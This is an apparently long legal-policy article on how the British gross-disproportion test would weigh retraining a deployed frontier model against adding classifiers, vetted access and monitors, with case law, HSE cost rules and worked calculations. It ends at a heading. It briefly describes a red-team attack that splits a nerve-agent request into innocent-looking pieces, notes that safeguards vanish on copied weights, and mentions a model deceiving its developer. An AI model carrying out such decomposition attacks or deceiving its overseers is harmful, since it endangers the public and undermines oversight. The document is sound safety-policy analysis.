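# Retraining a frontier AI model or adding external safeguards: how the costs weigh in a gross-disproportion test

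## The test of reasonable practicability and the two ways to make a deployed model safer

Reasonable practicability is the standard in British health and safety law for how much a business must do about a risk it creates. The business must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. Statutes word the duty as "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), while engineers and inspectors mostly say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law in most British workplaces, applies the same tests under both names. The standard developed around coal mines and factories, but anyone who runs something hazardous must decide whether making it safer is worth the cost. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, face that decision each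 time they find a new danger in a model the public is already using.

Suppose a developer put such a model into service four months ago. Its red team, the staff who attack the model to find its weaknesses, now discovers that a patient user can break a request for a nerve-agent recipe into innocent-looking pieces and get back answers that a trained chemist could assemble. As far as the logs show, nobody outside the company has done this. The developer can retrain the model until it stops giving those answers. Or it can leave the model alone, add a program that blocks such conversations, and limit the most detailed chemistry to customers whose identity and workplace it has checked. Doing nothing costs less than either option. The test determines whether the developer may do nothing, and whether it may choose a cheaper measure and refuse a more expensive one.

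### Where each measure acts

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. The developer sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, it runs trillions of words from websites, books and computer code through the model. At each step the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct token becomes slightly more likely. Most of the model's abilities, including those in chemistry, come from this stage. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then has it produce many answers and adjusts the weights towards those that score well, a method called reinforcement learning. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and developers also use it to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

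After training, the weights stay fixed and the developer copies them to its data centres. When a user sends a prompt, the service checks the account, adds the developer's standing instructions and uses the weights to compute one token from the whole text. It appends that token and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Millions of people can use the same weights at once, so a flaw in them is present in every conversation.

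Retraining means any change to those weights made for safety, from a short post-training update to a new pretraining run. For a short update, the developer would collect conversations like the red team's, pair them with refusals, train the model on the pairs, test the result and deploy the new weights. This mostly changes how the model tends to respond and leaves much of its underlying knowledge in place. A new pretraining run changes the model more deeply, because the developer removes the dangerous chemistry from the training data and trains the model again from the start.

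An external safeguard limits or monitors how a model is used without changing its weights. An access control comes first and determines who may use the model or one of its abilities. A classifier is a program that checks whether a prompt, a response or the model's internal activity is dangerous. It can block the exchange or trigger a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. A monitor scans conversations, often after the fact, and flags accounts for review. None of these removes anything from the model, and they protect only while the developer runs the service, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

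### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test that would apply to these options comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a colliery timberman who was killed when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a short note of the case from an advice organisation, sets out the statute behind it. Section 49 of the Coal Mines Act 1911 put an absolute duty on mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, but section 102(8) let an owner escape civil liability by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. A hidden defect had caused the fall. More than half of the existing roads had artificial support but this one had none, and the court had to decide whether the Coal Board had a good enough reason for the difference.

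Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner has to carry out a computation, with the quantum of risk on one scale and on the other the sacrifice, in "money, time or trouble", that averting it would take. If the owner shows a "gross disproportion" between them, the risk being insignificant beside the sacrifice, it has met its burden. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows. In symbols, if *S* is the sacrifice and *B* the value of the harm a measure would prevent, the duty-holder may refuse the measure only when

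*S* / *B* > *D*

where *D*, the disproportion factor, is a number above one that no court has fixed. Set *D* at one and the formula turns into ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a business may refuse anything that costs a pound more than it saves. The word "gross" makes it pay past that point.

The Coal Board lost because its officials had never asked whether they could reasonably support the roadway, so they had no evidence of the risk or the cost of reducing it, and nobody weighed the two. Asquith had also said that the owner must do the computation before the accident. A developer in the same position would need a record, written when the red team reported and not after an attack, of what each option would cost and how much risk it would remove.

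The duty-holder carries the burden partly because Parliament wrote the statute as an absolute duty followed by an exception, and whoever relies on the exception must prove that it applies. In 1968 a majority of the House of Lords read the Factories Act 1961 in the same way, although that Act put the qualification inside the duty itself. Another reason is that the duty-holder has control. The House of Lords decided *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* in 1990 on the basis that the general duties of employers fall on a person who can exercise complete control over the matters they cover, and Lord Goff described the onus of showing that a precaution was not reasonably practicable as resting on the defendant. The rule suits AI rather well, because nobody outside the company knows what a training run costs, how often the classifier misfires or what the red team tried.

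In *Walsh v CP Hart & Sons Ltd*, a High Court appeal, Spencer (2020) agreed that the employer's burden covers only precautions that are clear and obvious or that the injured person has raised. An employer cannot be expected to rebut a measure that somebody first thinks of in cross-examination. Retraining and classifiers would very likely count as clear and obvious, since developers routinely use both.

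### Whether the disproportion has to be gross

Some later judges have been uneasy with Asquith's word "gross". In Marshall v Gotham (1954), a mine roof had fallen and killed a man because of a rare geological condition that nobody knew how to detect. The owner could have propped every roof in the mine, but the House of Lords held that it did not have to. Lord Reid, who agreed with Asquith, said that a practicable precaution must be taken unless the whole circumstances make it unreasonable, and that courts should not lightly find it unreasonable when lives are at stake. He counted four things against the props: the danger was very rare, the trouble and expense would have been considerable though not prohibitive, the props would not have given anything like complete protection, and they would have created a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that the ratio of risk to sacrifice could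 settle such cases alone.

Half of Lord Reid's list concerns how well the precaution works, so it matters for the choice between retraining and safeguards. A classifier that stops clumsy attempts at misuse but misses careful ones gets credit only for the attempts it stops. If the developer releases more dangerous abilities because the classifier is in place, that also counts against it.

The sharpest challenge to the word "gross" came in an industrial deafness case, *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011). According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 until 2001 and lost some of her hearing to noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice had recommended a limit of 90. The Court of Appeal found for her, and Lady Justice Smith wrote that an employer refusing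 a precaution must show at least a "substantial disproportion". The Supreme Court reversed the decision by three to two. In the full judgment, Lord Mance called her phrase an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires the employer only to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, a commentary for solicitors, reads this as a ruling by the majority that the disproportion need not be gross. The judgments only weakly support that reading. Lord Mance had already decided that the factories were safe by the standards of their day, so he wrote that the question of how to interpret the qualification did not strictly arise. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs just before the remark, but not the remark itself. He also repeated Lady Justice Smith's description of Edwards as the classic exposition of the term. Lord Saville agreed with both in a few lines.

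Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, criticise the gross-disproportion test on different grounds. They point out that the Court of Appeal never applied it in Edwards, because it had no evidence to weigh. They also argue that breach of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a crime, that criminal liability should require a worse lapse than liability to pay compensation, and that a test weighted so heavily against the employer reverses that order. They are right about Edwards. Their argument about crime also has some force, but accepting it would require the courts to give the same words a less demanding meaning in the statute that Parliament chose to back with criminal penalties.

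Spencer faced this question in Walsh. A delivery worker had fallen about a metre from the back of a van while the tail lift was down and suffered serious head injuries. The county court judge, following Lord Mance, simply balanced the risk against the trouble of keeping the lift raised and found for the employer. Spencer allowed the appeal. He traced the stronger test back to a 1938 House of Lords case, in which Lord Atkin had excused a mine owner because the trouble of further protection was "so disproportionate" to a few minutes' exposure. That argument relies heavily on the word "so". His argument from purpose is better: if a mere balance were enough, the employer's duty would no longer be onerous, and Parliament meant the defence as a "long stop" for very limited circumstances. He also gave the employer no credit for its clean record, because the danger was foreseeable and the company's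 own paperwork rated falls from height as a high risk.

The regulators have consistently required gross disproportion. HSE allows a business to rule out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reissued in October 2025, gives inspectors the same rule and cites Edwards as the authority. A developer working out what the British test would require should therefore assume that the disproportion must be gross. Lord Mance's remark might help it in an appeal, but would be a poor basis for a safety programme.

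### Relevant good practice

Most duty-holders never do Asquith's computation, because for familiar dangers the regulator already has a list of controls, called relevant good practice, that normally satisfy the duty. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines relevant good practice as standards that HSE has judged and recognised as satisfying the law when a business applies them properly to a relevant case. Whoever set the standard has in principle already weighed risk, cost and feasibility, so businesses need not repeat the exercise for every ladder and machine guard.

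Good practice is different from best practice, which goes beyond what the law demands. Good practice also has no statutory basis. ONR describes it as a concept of regulatory policy that would probably persuade a court and that a duty-holder may depart from. If a duty-holder does depart from it, HSE wants assurance that the alternative leaves the risk no greater. ONR tells inspectors that nobody should use cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice unless the substitute is demonstrably equivalent or better. A duty-holder who finds good practice too expensive therefore still has to find an alternative that works as well.

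ONR ranks sources of good practice by weight. Codes of practice approved under statute come first, followed by the regulators' published guidance, then documents from standards bodies, other government departments and professional or industry groups. Unwritten but well-established practice across an industry comes last.

### Whether AI has any

Classifiers and vetted access could qualify only at the bottom of that ranking, but there is a reasonable case that they do. Anthropic has run classifiers against chemical and biological misuse on its strongest models since May 2025, and OpenAI deployed comparable safeguards a few months later. Both companies also exempt some vetted professionals from blocks that apply to everyone else. A developer that keeps its model weights private would have trouble justifying running no classifier after finding the nerve-agent problem.

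The case against treating these safeguards as good practice is stronger. HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice or reduce risks far enough, and this one is not universal. Developers that publish their weights cannot enforce a classifier or an account check on the copies. The practice in its present form is also less than a year and a half old, and each developer decides for itself what its classifiers cover and how many attacks they may miss. HSE will recognise a practice only if someone can specify it clearly and define the circumstances in which it applies. It also looks for practices that make the most of inherent safety and rely as little as possible on procedural controls, a criterion that account vetting, a procedural control, fits poorly. No regulator has recognised any safeguard for frontier models as good practice under a duty of this kind,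 and that alone decides the matter because HSE's definition of good practice requires recognition.

Baker suggests that formal recognition of a code would not settle the question either. The average employer in the knitting trade could rely on the 1972 code until the late 1980s and faced liability only from January 1990. Two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by early 1983 that noise below the limit would damage some workers' hearing, and they faced liability from the start of 1985. Lord Dyson also said that following a code gives no defence if heavy lobbying has lowered its standards, if it covers a field where apathy has set in, or if it has fallen behind the technology. An AI code could fall behind within months. A developer whose own red team has found a way round the usual safeguards also seems much closer to Courtaulds' position than to the average employer's.

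O'Leary complains that this treats an employer who investigates risks more harshly than one who avoids learning about them. The complaint is serious for AI, because nearly everything known about the dangers of these models comes from testing that developers do or allow. A partial answer is that a duty-holder must deal with reasonably foreseeable dangers, and a frontier developer that declined to test for chemical misuse could hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable.

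Without good practice to follow, the developer has to reason from first principles. ONR says good practice is less helpful in novel cases, where it is usually only the starting point for a fuller demonstration. In those cases, inspectors expect the duty-holder to document all the options it considered, including partial measures and combinations, and to choose the safest that is reasonably practicable. Where the consequences could be severe, HSE says it gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable. The developer with the nerve-agent problem would therefore have to work out the cost of the post-training update, the new pretraining run, the classifier and the vetting scheme, separately and in combination, and state how much each option reduces the risk.

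### What force the test has for AI

None of the main laws written for AI uses the ALARP test. Researchers have proposed it, mostly those who want developers to produce safety cases, the structured written arguments that nuclear operators prepare to show that a plant is safe enough. They adopted ALARP along with the rest of that method. Their proposals are not binding, and as of October 2026 the statutes that do bind developers of frontier models differ from the test in substance as well as wording.

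The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable ones, to "assess and mitigate" that risk, but does not say how much they must spend. Developers may sign the accompanying code of practice to show compliance. A signatory decides in advance what level of risk is acceptable and applies safety mitigations until the model meets those criteria. The code lists filtering inputs and outputs, staging access and fine-tuning the model to refuse as examples of mitigations, without ranking them. Even if a British regulator adopted the code as good practice, it would not settle whether the developer should retrain. For a separate class of "high-risk" AI systems, the Act contains duties, not yet in application, to reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible". This standard appears stricter than reasonable practicability because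 it does not mention cost.

American state law relies mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. The version that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred a developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Ordinary negligence law applies as well. Judge Learned Hand gave its best-known American formula in 1947. It compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, which is Asquith's computation with *D* set at one.

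In the nerve-agent case, a test of acceptable risk and a test of reasonable practicability can lead to opposite conclusions. If the developer's existing refusals already keep the risk within its own published limit, it may not have to do more under an acceptability standard. Under the British test of reasonable practicability, it would still have to add the classifier unless the cost were grossly disproportionate, because, as ONR insists, the duty still applies however small or tolerable the risk has become.

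Britain has no statute on frontier models, but the Health and Safety at Work Act is not confined to any industry. Section 3 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its undertaking does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the large American developers employ staff there. Several features of the law would help a prosecutor bring a case against a developer. A "risk" under section 3 means the possibility of danger, so the prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone was hurt. HSE tells duty-holders to consider risks that start with events outside their control if they can mitigate the consequences, which might cover misuse by a malicious customer. In Baker, Lord Dyson described the equivalent section of the Factories Act as "always speaking", meaning that it can cover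 technology Parliament could not have foreseen, and Elliott and Appleby report that the Court of Appeal has since treated Baker as relevant to the 1974 Act.

This argument is untested, however, as no court or regulator is known to have applied section 3 to a language model's weights or safeguards. A defendant would dispute whether answering a stranger's question exposes anyone to a risk within the meaning of the Act, and whether a model trained and served from another country forms part of a British undertaking. The Act is also limited to health and safety. A nerve agent clearly threatens both, but a model that helped a thief empty bank accounts would fall outside the Act, even if its developer could have prevented the theft at little cost.

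## Which costs count, and how far they must exceed the benefit

Asquith described the sacrifice as money, time or trouble and did not elaborate. HSE and ONR have since decided which costs a business may count under those headings. A frontier developer that copied figures from its accounts would get several of them wrong, because the test excludes some expenses that matter a great deal to a company and counts others only in part. Most of the rules are in the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* that HSE wrote for inspectors who review a business's calculations.

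### What the developer may count

A business may count what it spends to install a measure, operate it, maintain it and train staff to use it. It may also count lost output. If a chemical company shuts a plant solely to fit a new valve, it may count the business it loses during the shutdown. It may also count a permanent slowdown, as in HSE's example of a new guard that makes a machine less efficient. ONR lets a power company include the profit it loses while a station is off. But a company that could do the work during an outage it had already planned may count only the days the work adds to that outage. If lost output is a main reason for refusing a measure, HSE expects the company to show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the conclusion.

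HSE treats delayed output differently from lost output. When work on an oil platform halts production, the oil stays in the field and the operator can sell it later, so the operator may count as a cost only the interest on the delayed income, plus some running costs. At 3.5% a year, the interest on $100m of profit delayed by three months is less than $1m. If the profit is lost for good, the operator can count all $100m.

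AI developers would argue that delays destroy income, and they would be right about a model they take offline. HSE's rule of counting only lost interest applies to plants whose life depends on how long they have run. A model instead ages with the calendar, because rivals release better models every few months whether or not it is running, so three months offline permanently loses three months of sales. The argument is weaker when a safety fix ties up engineers and chips and delays the next model. That model may stay on sale just as long after a late launch, in which case most of its income is postponed, and the developer would have to show that it was lost.

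The developer's ability to pay is irrelevant. HSE does not consider a duty-holder's size or finances, because it wants all duty-holders to face the same standard, so a start-up short of cash is treated the same as a company with billions in revenue. ONR is slightly more flexible and sometimes counts a duty-holder's priorities and its means of doing the work as "time" or "trouble". A small developer with only one team able to retrain the model might therefore count the other safety work that team would have to postpone, but not pressure from its investors.

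Under HSE's rule, the developer also may not count costs that other people bear, such as the trouble a classifier causes to harmless users. It must also leave out spending beyond what the measure needs. If a short post-training update would stop the nerve-agent answers, the developer cannot price retraining as a new pretraining run and then refuse it as too expensive. When a developer trains a new version that is both safer and better at programming, only the extra cost of the safety work counts.

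The developer subtracts any savings a measure produces from its cost. If a classifier spares analysts from reading thousands of flagged conversations, for example, the wages saved come off the cost of running it. HSE counts these savings separately from safety benefits because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefits. With a factor of 10, a pound of prevented harm can justify ten pounds of spending, while a pound saved on wages justifies one.

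Lost custom is the hardest cost to classify. HSE mentions customers, reputation and share price only as things a company may lose after a major accident, and does not require a duty-holder to consider them. It states no rule for customers who leave because of a safety measure. The closest guidance is that ONR accepts lost profit as a cost, and HSE accepts productivity losses that result directly from the measure. By analogy, a developer whose classifier kept blocking chemists' work could probably count the profit it lost when they moved to a rival. An inspector could reasonably object if the rival owed the same duty, because the rival should then be running a classifier too and the chemists would gain nothing by moving. The loss would be more credible if the rival published its weights or operated beyond the reach of British law.

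HSE defines the inputs to a safety measure as additional human, physical and financial resources, so salaries and chips that a developer would have paid for anyway may not count. The rules apply to the main costs of making a model safer as follows.

| Cost | Rule | What the developer may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Cost of installing the measure, and nothing beyond what it needs | The rental bill for the safety work or, for chips the developer owns, their running cost and the value of the work they would otherwise have done |
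| Staff | Additional resources only | Extra hires and overtime, plus the value of other work that existing staff give up |
| Re-evaluation | Cost of installing the measure | Tests that the changed model or new safeguard needs before release, but not tests already due |
| Delay | Lost output in full, late output at interest | Profit lost for good while a model is offline; interest and extra running costs where income only comes later |
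| Inference overhead | Cost of operation | Extra computing for each request, over the model's remaining service life |
| Lost custom | Probably lost profit, if it results directly from the measure | Profit from customers who leave, after subtracting the cost of serving them |

Some of these costs overlap. If the next model ships late because its chips were used for the safety run, the developer may count the lost months only once.

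### Putting a price on the benefit

As benefits, the developer must count every reduction in harm to workers, the public and the wider community. This harm includes deaths, injuries and illness, and can include the cost of emergency services, evacuation and decontamination. If a measure aimed at one kind of accident also prevents others, the developer counts those benefits too. For example, if a classifier built for nerve agents also stops recipes for explosives, the developer counts both benefits.

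HSE converts harm to people into money using average values for human cost, lost output and medical care. In the 2003 prices it still publishes, a prevented death counts as £1,336,800, or twice that for cancer, a permanently incapacitating injury as £207,200 and a slight injury as £300. The Treasury's current value of preventing a death appears to be about £1.8m, based on a comparison in the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's report for the government, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). The Taskforce calculated that a railway project's £100m tunnel to shield 300 bats valued each bat at more than £300,000, a sixth of the Treasury's figure for a human life.

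Future amounts also need discounting, since people prefer to receive benefits early and pay costs late. HSE lets a business discount safety benefits by at most 1.5% a year but requires at least 3.5% for costs. This gap favours safety in long projects, because a pound of cost 25 years away counts as 42p and a pound of benefit as 69p. For a model that will be in service for another year or two, the gap changes the ratio of cost to benefit by a few per cent, which hardly matters.

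### The disproportion factor

The usual figures for *D*, the disproportion factor, come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. HSE lists these figures as a rule of thumb and says it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross. ONR repeats the figures in its 2025 guide.

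HSE later tied the factor to three bands of risk. It calls a risk unacceptable if society would not normally live with it for long whatever the benefits, broadly acceptable if it resembles the everyday risk of crossing a road, and tolerable if it lies between the two. In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular for inspectors of major industrial hazards, the factor was at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Inspectors used their judgement between those points. HSE has since withdrawn the circular, so a developer could cite it only as evidence of how inspectors have reasoned.

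It is unclear whether 10 is a ceiling. HSE treats a factor above 10 as unlikely in its checklist, but in the circular 10 was the minimum at the top of the scale. A developer would be wise to use 10 as a working figure for serious public risks and be ready to explain why a higher factor would not apply.

Choosing a band is hard for AI because the risk to any one person can be tiny while the possible death toll is large. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people in Britain. With roughly 70 million residents, that adds about a 1 in 70 million chance of death a year for the average person. HSE's threshold for a broadly acceptable risk to a member of the public, as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reports it, is one in a million. On individual risk alone, the factor would be near 1 or 2. But HSE also wants societal risk, the chance of many deaths at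 once, to be taken into account, because people are more averse to one accident that kills ten than to ten accidents that kill one each. In the circular, it told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and to require a measure if either showed it to be reasonably practicable. That points to the upper end of the scale for misuse that could kill thousands.

HSE's worked example uses a factor of 10. A chemical plant has 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE multiplies each number of casualties by its price, the annual probability and the 25 years. This gives £6,684 for the deaths, £2,072 for the permanent injuries, £512 for the serious injuries and £15 for the slight ones, so eliminating the risk would be worth £9,283. With the factor of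 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to do it. The company would have to justify using any smaller factor. Raising all the prices in line with the Treasury's £1.8m would increase the benefit to about £12,500 and the limit to about £125,000.

These sums are small for an explosion that could kill 20 people, because the plant has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of such an explosion over its remaining life. HSE offers the method as a coarse way to screen measures, without discounting or inflation. It still shows that gross disproportion does not require a company to spend without limit on every frightening scenario, as long as someone can estimate the scenario's probability.

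### The same arithmetic for a catastrophe

The calculation has three parts besides the cost. Write *C* for the cost of the measure after savings, Δ*p* for the amount by which it lowers the probability of the accident over the period it protects, and *H* for the harm in money. The benefit is then Δ*p* × *H*, and the developer must take the measure unless

*C* > *D* × Δ*p* × *H*

For the chemical plant, *H* is about £37m and Δ*p* is 1 in 4,000. Dividing both sides by *D* × *H* gives the smallest reduction in probability that obliges the developer to act:

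Δ*p* = *C* / (*D* × *H*)

Suppose a retraining run would cost $500m and the catastrophe it guards against would do $1tn of harm, equivalent to more than 400,000 deaths at $1.30 to the pound and £1.8m a life. With a factor of 10, the developer must retrain if doing so lowers the probability of the catastrophe by at least $500m divided by $10tn, or 1 in 20,000. Doubling the harm would halve this threshold.

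| Harm prevented | Threshold for a $500m measure, *D* = 10 | Threshold for a $500m measure, *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| $10bn | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| $100bn | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| $1tn | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The nerve-agent case belongs nearer the top of this table. An attack that killed 1,000 people would do £1.8bn of harm in deaths alone. A £1m safeguard would be compulsory if it cut the chance of such an attack by 1 in 18,000, and a £50m safeguard would be compulsory if it cut the chance by 1 in 360. The developer could plausibly defend refusing the £50m safeguard with evidence that few people with the necessary training would attempt an attack, but refusing the £1m one would be very hard to defend.

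### When nobody knows the probability

Engineers can estimate how often a pressure vessel fails from the records of thousands of similar vessels, but no such record exists for catastrophes that people cause with language models. A red team can measure how often an attack gets past the model's refusals, but the developer also needs to know how many people would attempt the attack, how many could turn the answers into a weapon and how many would otherwise have found the information elsewhere. Specialists could reasonably put Δ*p* for the $500m run anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. The developer would have to spend up to $10bn under the highest estimate, but could refuse any measure costing more than $10m under the lowest.

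HSE's rules make it difficult to avoid this problem by choosing a middle value. If the developer's best estimate is 1 in 30,000, the benefit is about $33m and retraining costs 15 times as much, which exceeds the factor of 10. But HSE also expects a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the answer changes when the assumptions do. If an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, a cost less than 3 times the limit is not compelling evidence that the measure is unreasonable, unless the business has already used the extreme value. Here the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction, and the cost is only 1.5 times the limit. Retraining would have to cost about 300 times the benefit for the developer to refuse it comfortably.

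Averaging over the range gives the developer limited help, because the highest estimates dominate the average. If it gives 90% weight to 1 in 1,000,000 and 10% to 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1 in 10,000, twice the threshold for a $500m measure. Even with 5% weight on the pessimistic estimate, the average would be slightly above the threshold, and the developer would have to retrain. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much weight it gives its most worried specialists, which this calculation cannot determine.

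In the withdrawn circular, HSE told inspectors to apply the precautionary principle if there was evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis that serious harm might occur, even if it was unlikely, and if the information was too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure with confidence. HSE also expected duty-holders facing great uncertainty to take measures that were "prima-facie reasonable". That standard works well for a £1m classifier, which looks reasonable once the red team has obtained nerve-agent instructions. It helps much less with a $500m retraining run, because people would dispute whether the run is reasonable.

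A critic could object that the test would then justify any spending. Human extinction would do about £14,000tn of harm, at £1.8m for each of eight billion people. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend £500m to reduce the probability of extinction by 1 in 290 million. The developer carries the burden of proof, and nobody could prove that a given precaution would reduce the probability by less than that. Anyone could therefore win the argument for one safety measure after another by mentioning extinction.

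A measure's benefit is only the reduction in risk it causes, however large the catastrophe. A classifier trained on chemistry questions has an obvious way to reduce nerve-agent misuse but no way to stop a model from deceiving its developer, so the risk of extinction from such deception adds nothing to the classifier's benefit. HSE's requirement for evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis likewise excludes many speculative claims. But this limit is not entirely firm, because HSE also says that whether an unlikely event such as an earthquake needs attention depends on its consequences.

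Large stakes also magnify the harm a precaution might do. Retraining can introduce a new weakness, and a blocked user may move to a model that nobody monitors. Where a measure shifts the same hazard onto other people, HSE deducts the added risk from the benefit. If the developer has good evidence on both sides and still cannot tell whether the total risk rises or falls, it has no positive Δ*p* to put into the formula. This argument is easy to abuse, because almost any safeguard could conceivably backfire. A developer that relies on it should have to support a claim of harm as well as it would support a claim of benefit.

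The most practical reply is to pay for better evidence before paying for the measure. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) estimated the value of such evidence for a machine-learning model that checks X-ray images of welds for defects. They tested the model on 246 images, expressed their uncertainty about its error rates as probabilities, and calculated how much a company would save if it knew those rates exactly before choosing the model, a human inspector or a mixture of the two. Knowing the rates was worth up to £5,107 for 100 welds with the most dangerous defect, but nothing for sound welds, because no result would have changed the choice.

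The same method applies to the $500m run. If the developer gives the high estimate 10% weight and the low one 90%, it has to retrain. A study that showed for certain which estimate was right would have a 90% chance of avoiding a $500m expense whose benefit, even multiplied by 10, was only $10m, so the study would be worth up to about $440m. No real study could provide that certainty, because red-teaming cannot show how many attackers there will be. But a few million dollars of testing would be easy to justify, and a developer that refused to spend it could hardly rely on its own ignorance. Di Francesco and colleagues stop testing when it costs more than it saves, so they effectively set *D* at one. The British test would require testing beyond that point.

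These replies weaken the objection but don't defeat it. When a measure has a proven mechanism and the harm is enormous, a business applying the formula must still spend a great deal of money for a small reduction in probability. The regulators answer that the formula should never be the sole basis for a decision. HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a complete case, and ONR describes the judgement as primarily qualitative, with numbers in support. Neither lets a business use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk. HSE also accepts that, in rare cases, it could not reject a dangerous design if the essence of the business depended on it, and would instead ask how to make that design as safe as reasonably practicable. A developer could fairly invoke this against a demand that it stop offering capable models altogether, but not to justify refusing to add a classifier.

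In November 2025, British nuclear regulators, companies and government departments agreed on principles for applying ALARP in their industry, to try to limit excessive caution. The principles, set out in the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), state that the legal duty does not mean eliminating risk at any cost, that effort should be proportionate to the risk, and that everyone involved should recognise when "enough evidence is enough". They allow order-of-magnitude estimates in place of extensive analysis. They create no new requirements, and nobody has assessed whether they suit other industries.

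Their warning about safety margins that accumulate across an assessment is especially useful for AI. A risk estimate might be built from four numbers: how many people would try an attack, how many would get past the safeguards, how many could make the weapon and how many would manage to use it. If a cautious analyst triples each one, the final figure is 81 times the best estimate, which is a far larger adjustment than a disproportion factor of 10. The developer should use its best estimate at each step and add caution once, openly, at the end. The principle about sufficient evidence transfers less well, because it applies to harms that are hard to distinguish from the risks of everyday life, and a chemical attack is not such a harm.

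### Proposals to replace gross disproportion

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants to abandon the gross-disproportion test. It argues that the case law is inconsistent, citing Lord Mance's remark in Baker, and that other countries do not use the concept. It recommends secondary legislation under the 1974 Act that would require only what is proportionate. A decision-maker would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of the harm, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a "desirable activity". The law firm Burges Salmon reads the proposal as an attempt to give effect to Lord Mance's view.

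The Taskforce makes a strong case that the nuclear industry overspends on safety, but a weaker one that the word "gross" is to blame. In one of its examples, an inspector questioned the position of a spent fuel pool in a Japanese reactor design and suggested alternatives, including one that needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after much delay and expense. The Taskforce calls the alternatives grossly disproportionate, so the existing test already allowed the company to refuse them. Elsewhere it reports that companies often add safety measures because they expect an argument with the regulator to cost more, and that they seldom use cost-benefit analysis for the cost side. A new test would not stop either habit. It is fair to criticise the existing test for leaving the disproportion factor undefined, which gives a company little confidence that it would win the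 argument.

For an AI developer, the reference to desirable activities would matter more than the lower factor. The present test leaves out benefits to people outside the business, but under the Taskforce's version a developer could argue that a classifier would hold back useful research in chemistry or medicine. Courts would then have to weigh that research against a small chance of mass murder, with no method for comparing the two.

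The UK government has been more cautious. Its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), commits it to defining "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for employers in the nuclear industry while maintaining the level of protection. The government planned to consult by the summer and finalise any changes before the end of the year. The response's own summary of the test shows why a definition would help. It reverses cost and benefit, saying that a measure is necessary provided that the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost.

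In 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), barristers asked how far the wider reforms might weaken regulatory independence and established principles of administrative law. The King's Speech in May then announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave few details. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), published in late July, the Taskforce's version of the test could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act if Parliament adopted it. If the definition applied only to nuclear employers, AI developers would remain under the present law.

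Whether a developer must do the $500m retraining run depends less on the Taskforce's reform than on the uncertain size of the run's benefit. Cutting the disproportion factor from 10 to 1 would raise the smallest risk reduction that requires retraining tenfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000, but the specialists' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. A developer whose best evidence indicated a reduction of 1 in 1,000 would have to retrain under either factor.

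## What retraining costs in computing and time

The $500m run in those examples is a new pretraining run, the most expensive way to change a model. Most safety fixes cost much less. A developer can sometimes train a fault out of a model in an afternoon and then spend weeks checking whether the fix worked. The cost it can weigh against the risk depends on how much of the training and testing it has to repeat.

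### Four depths of retraining

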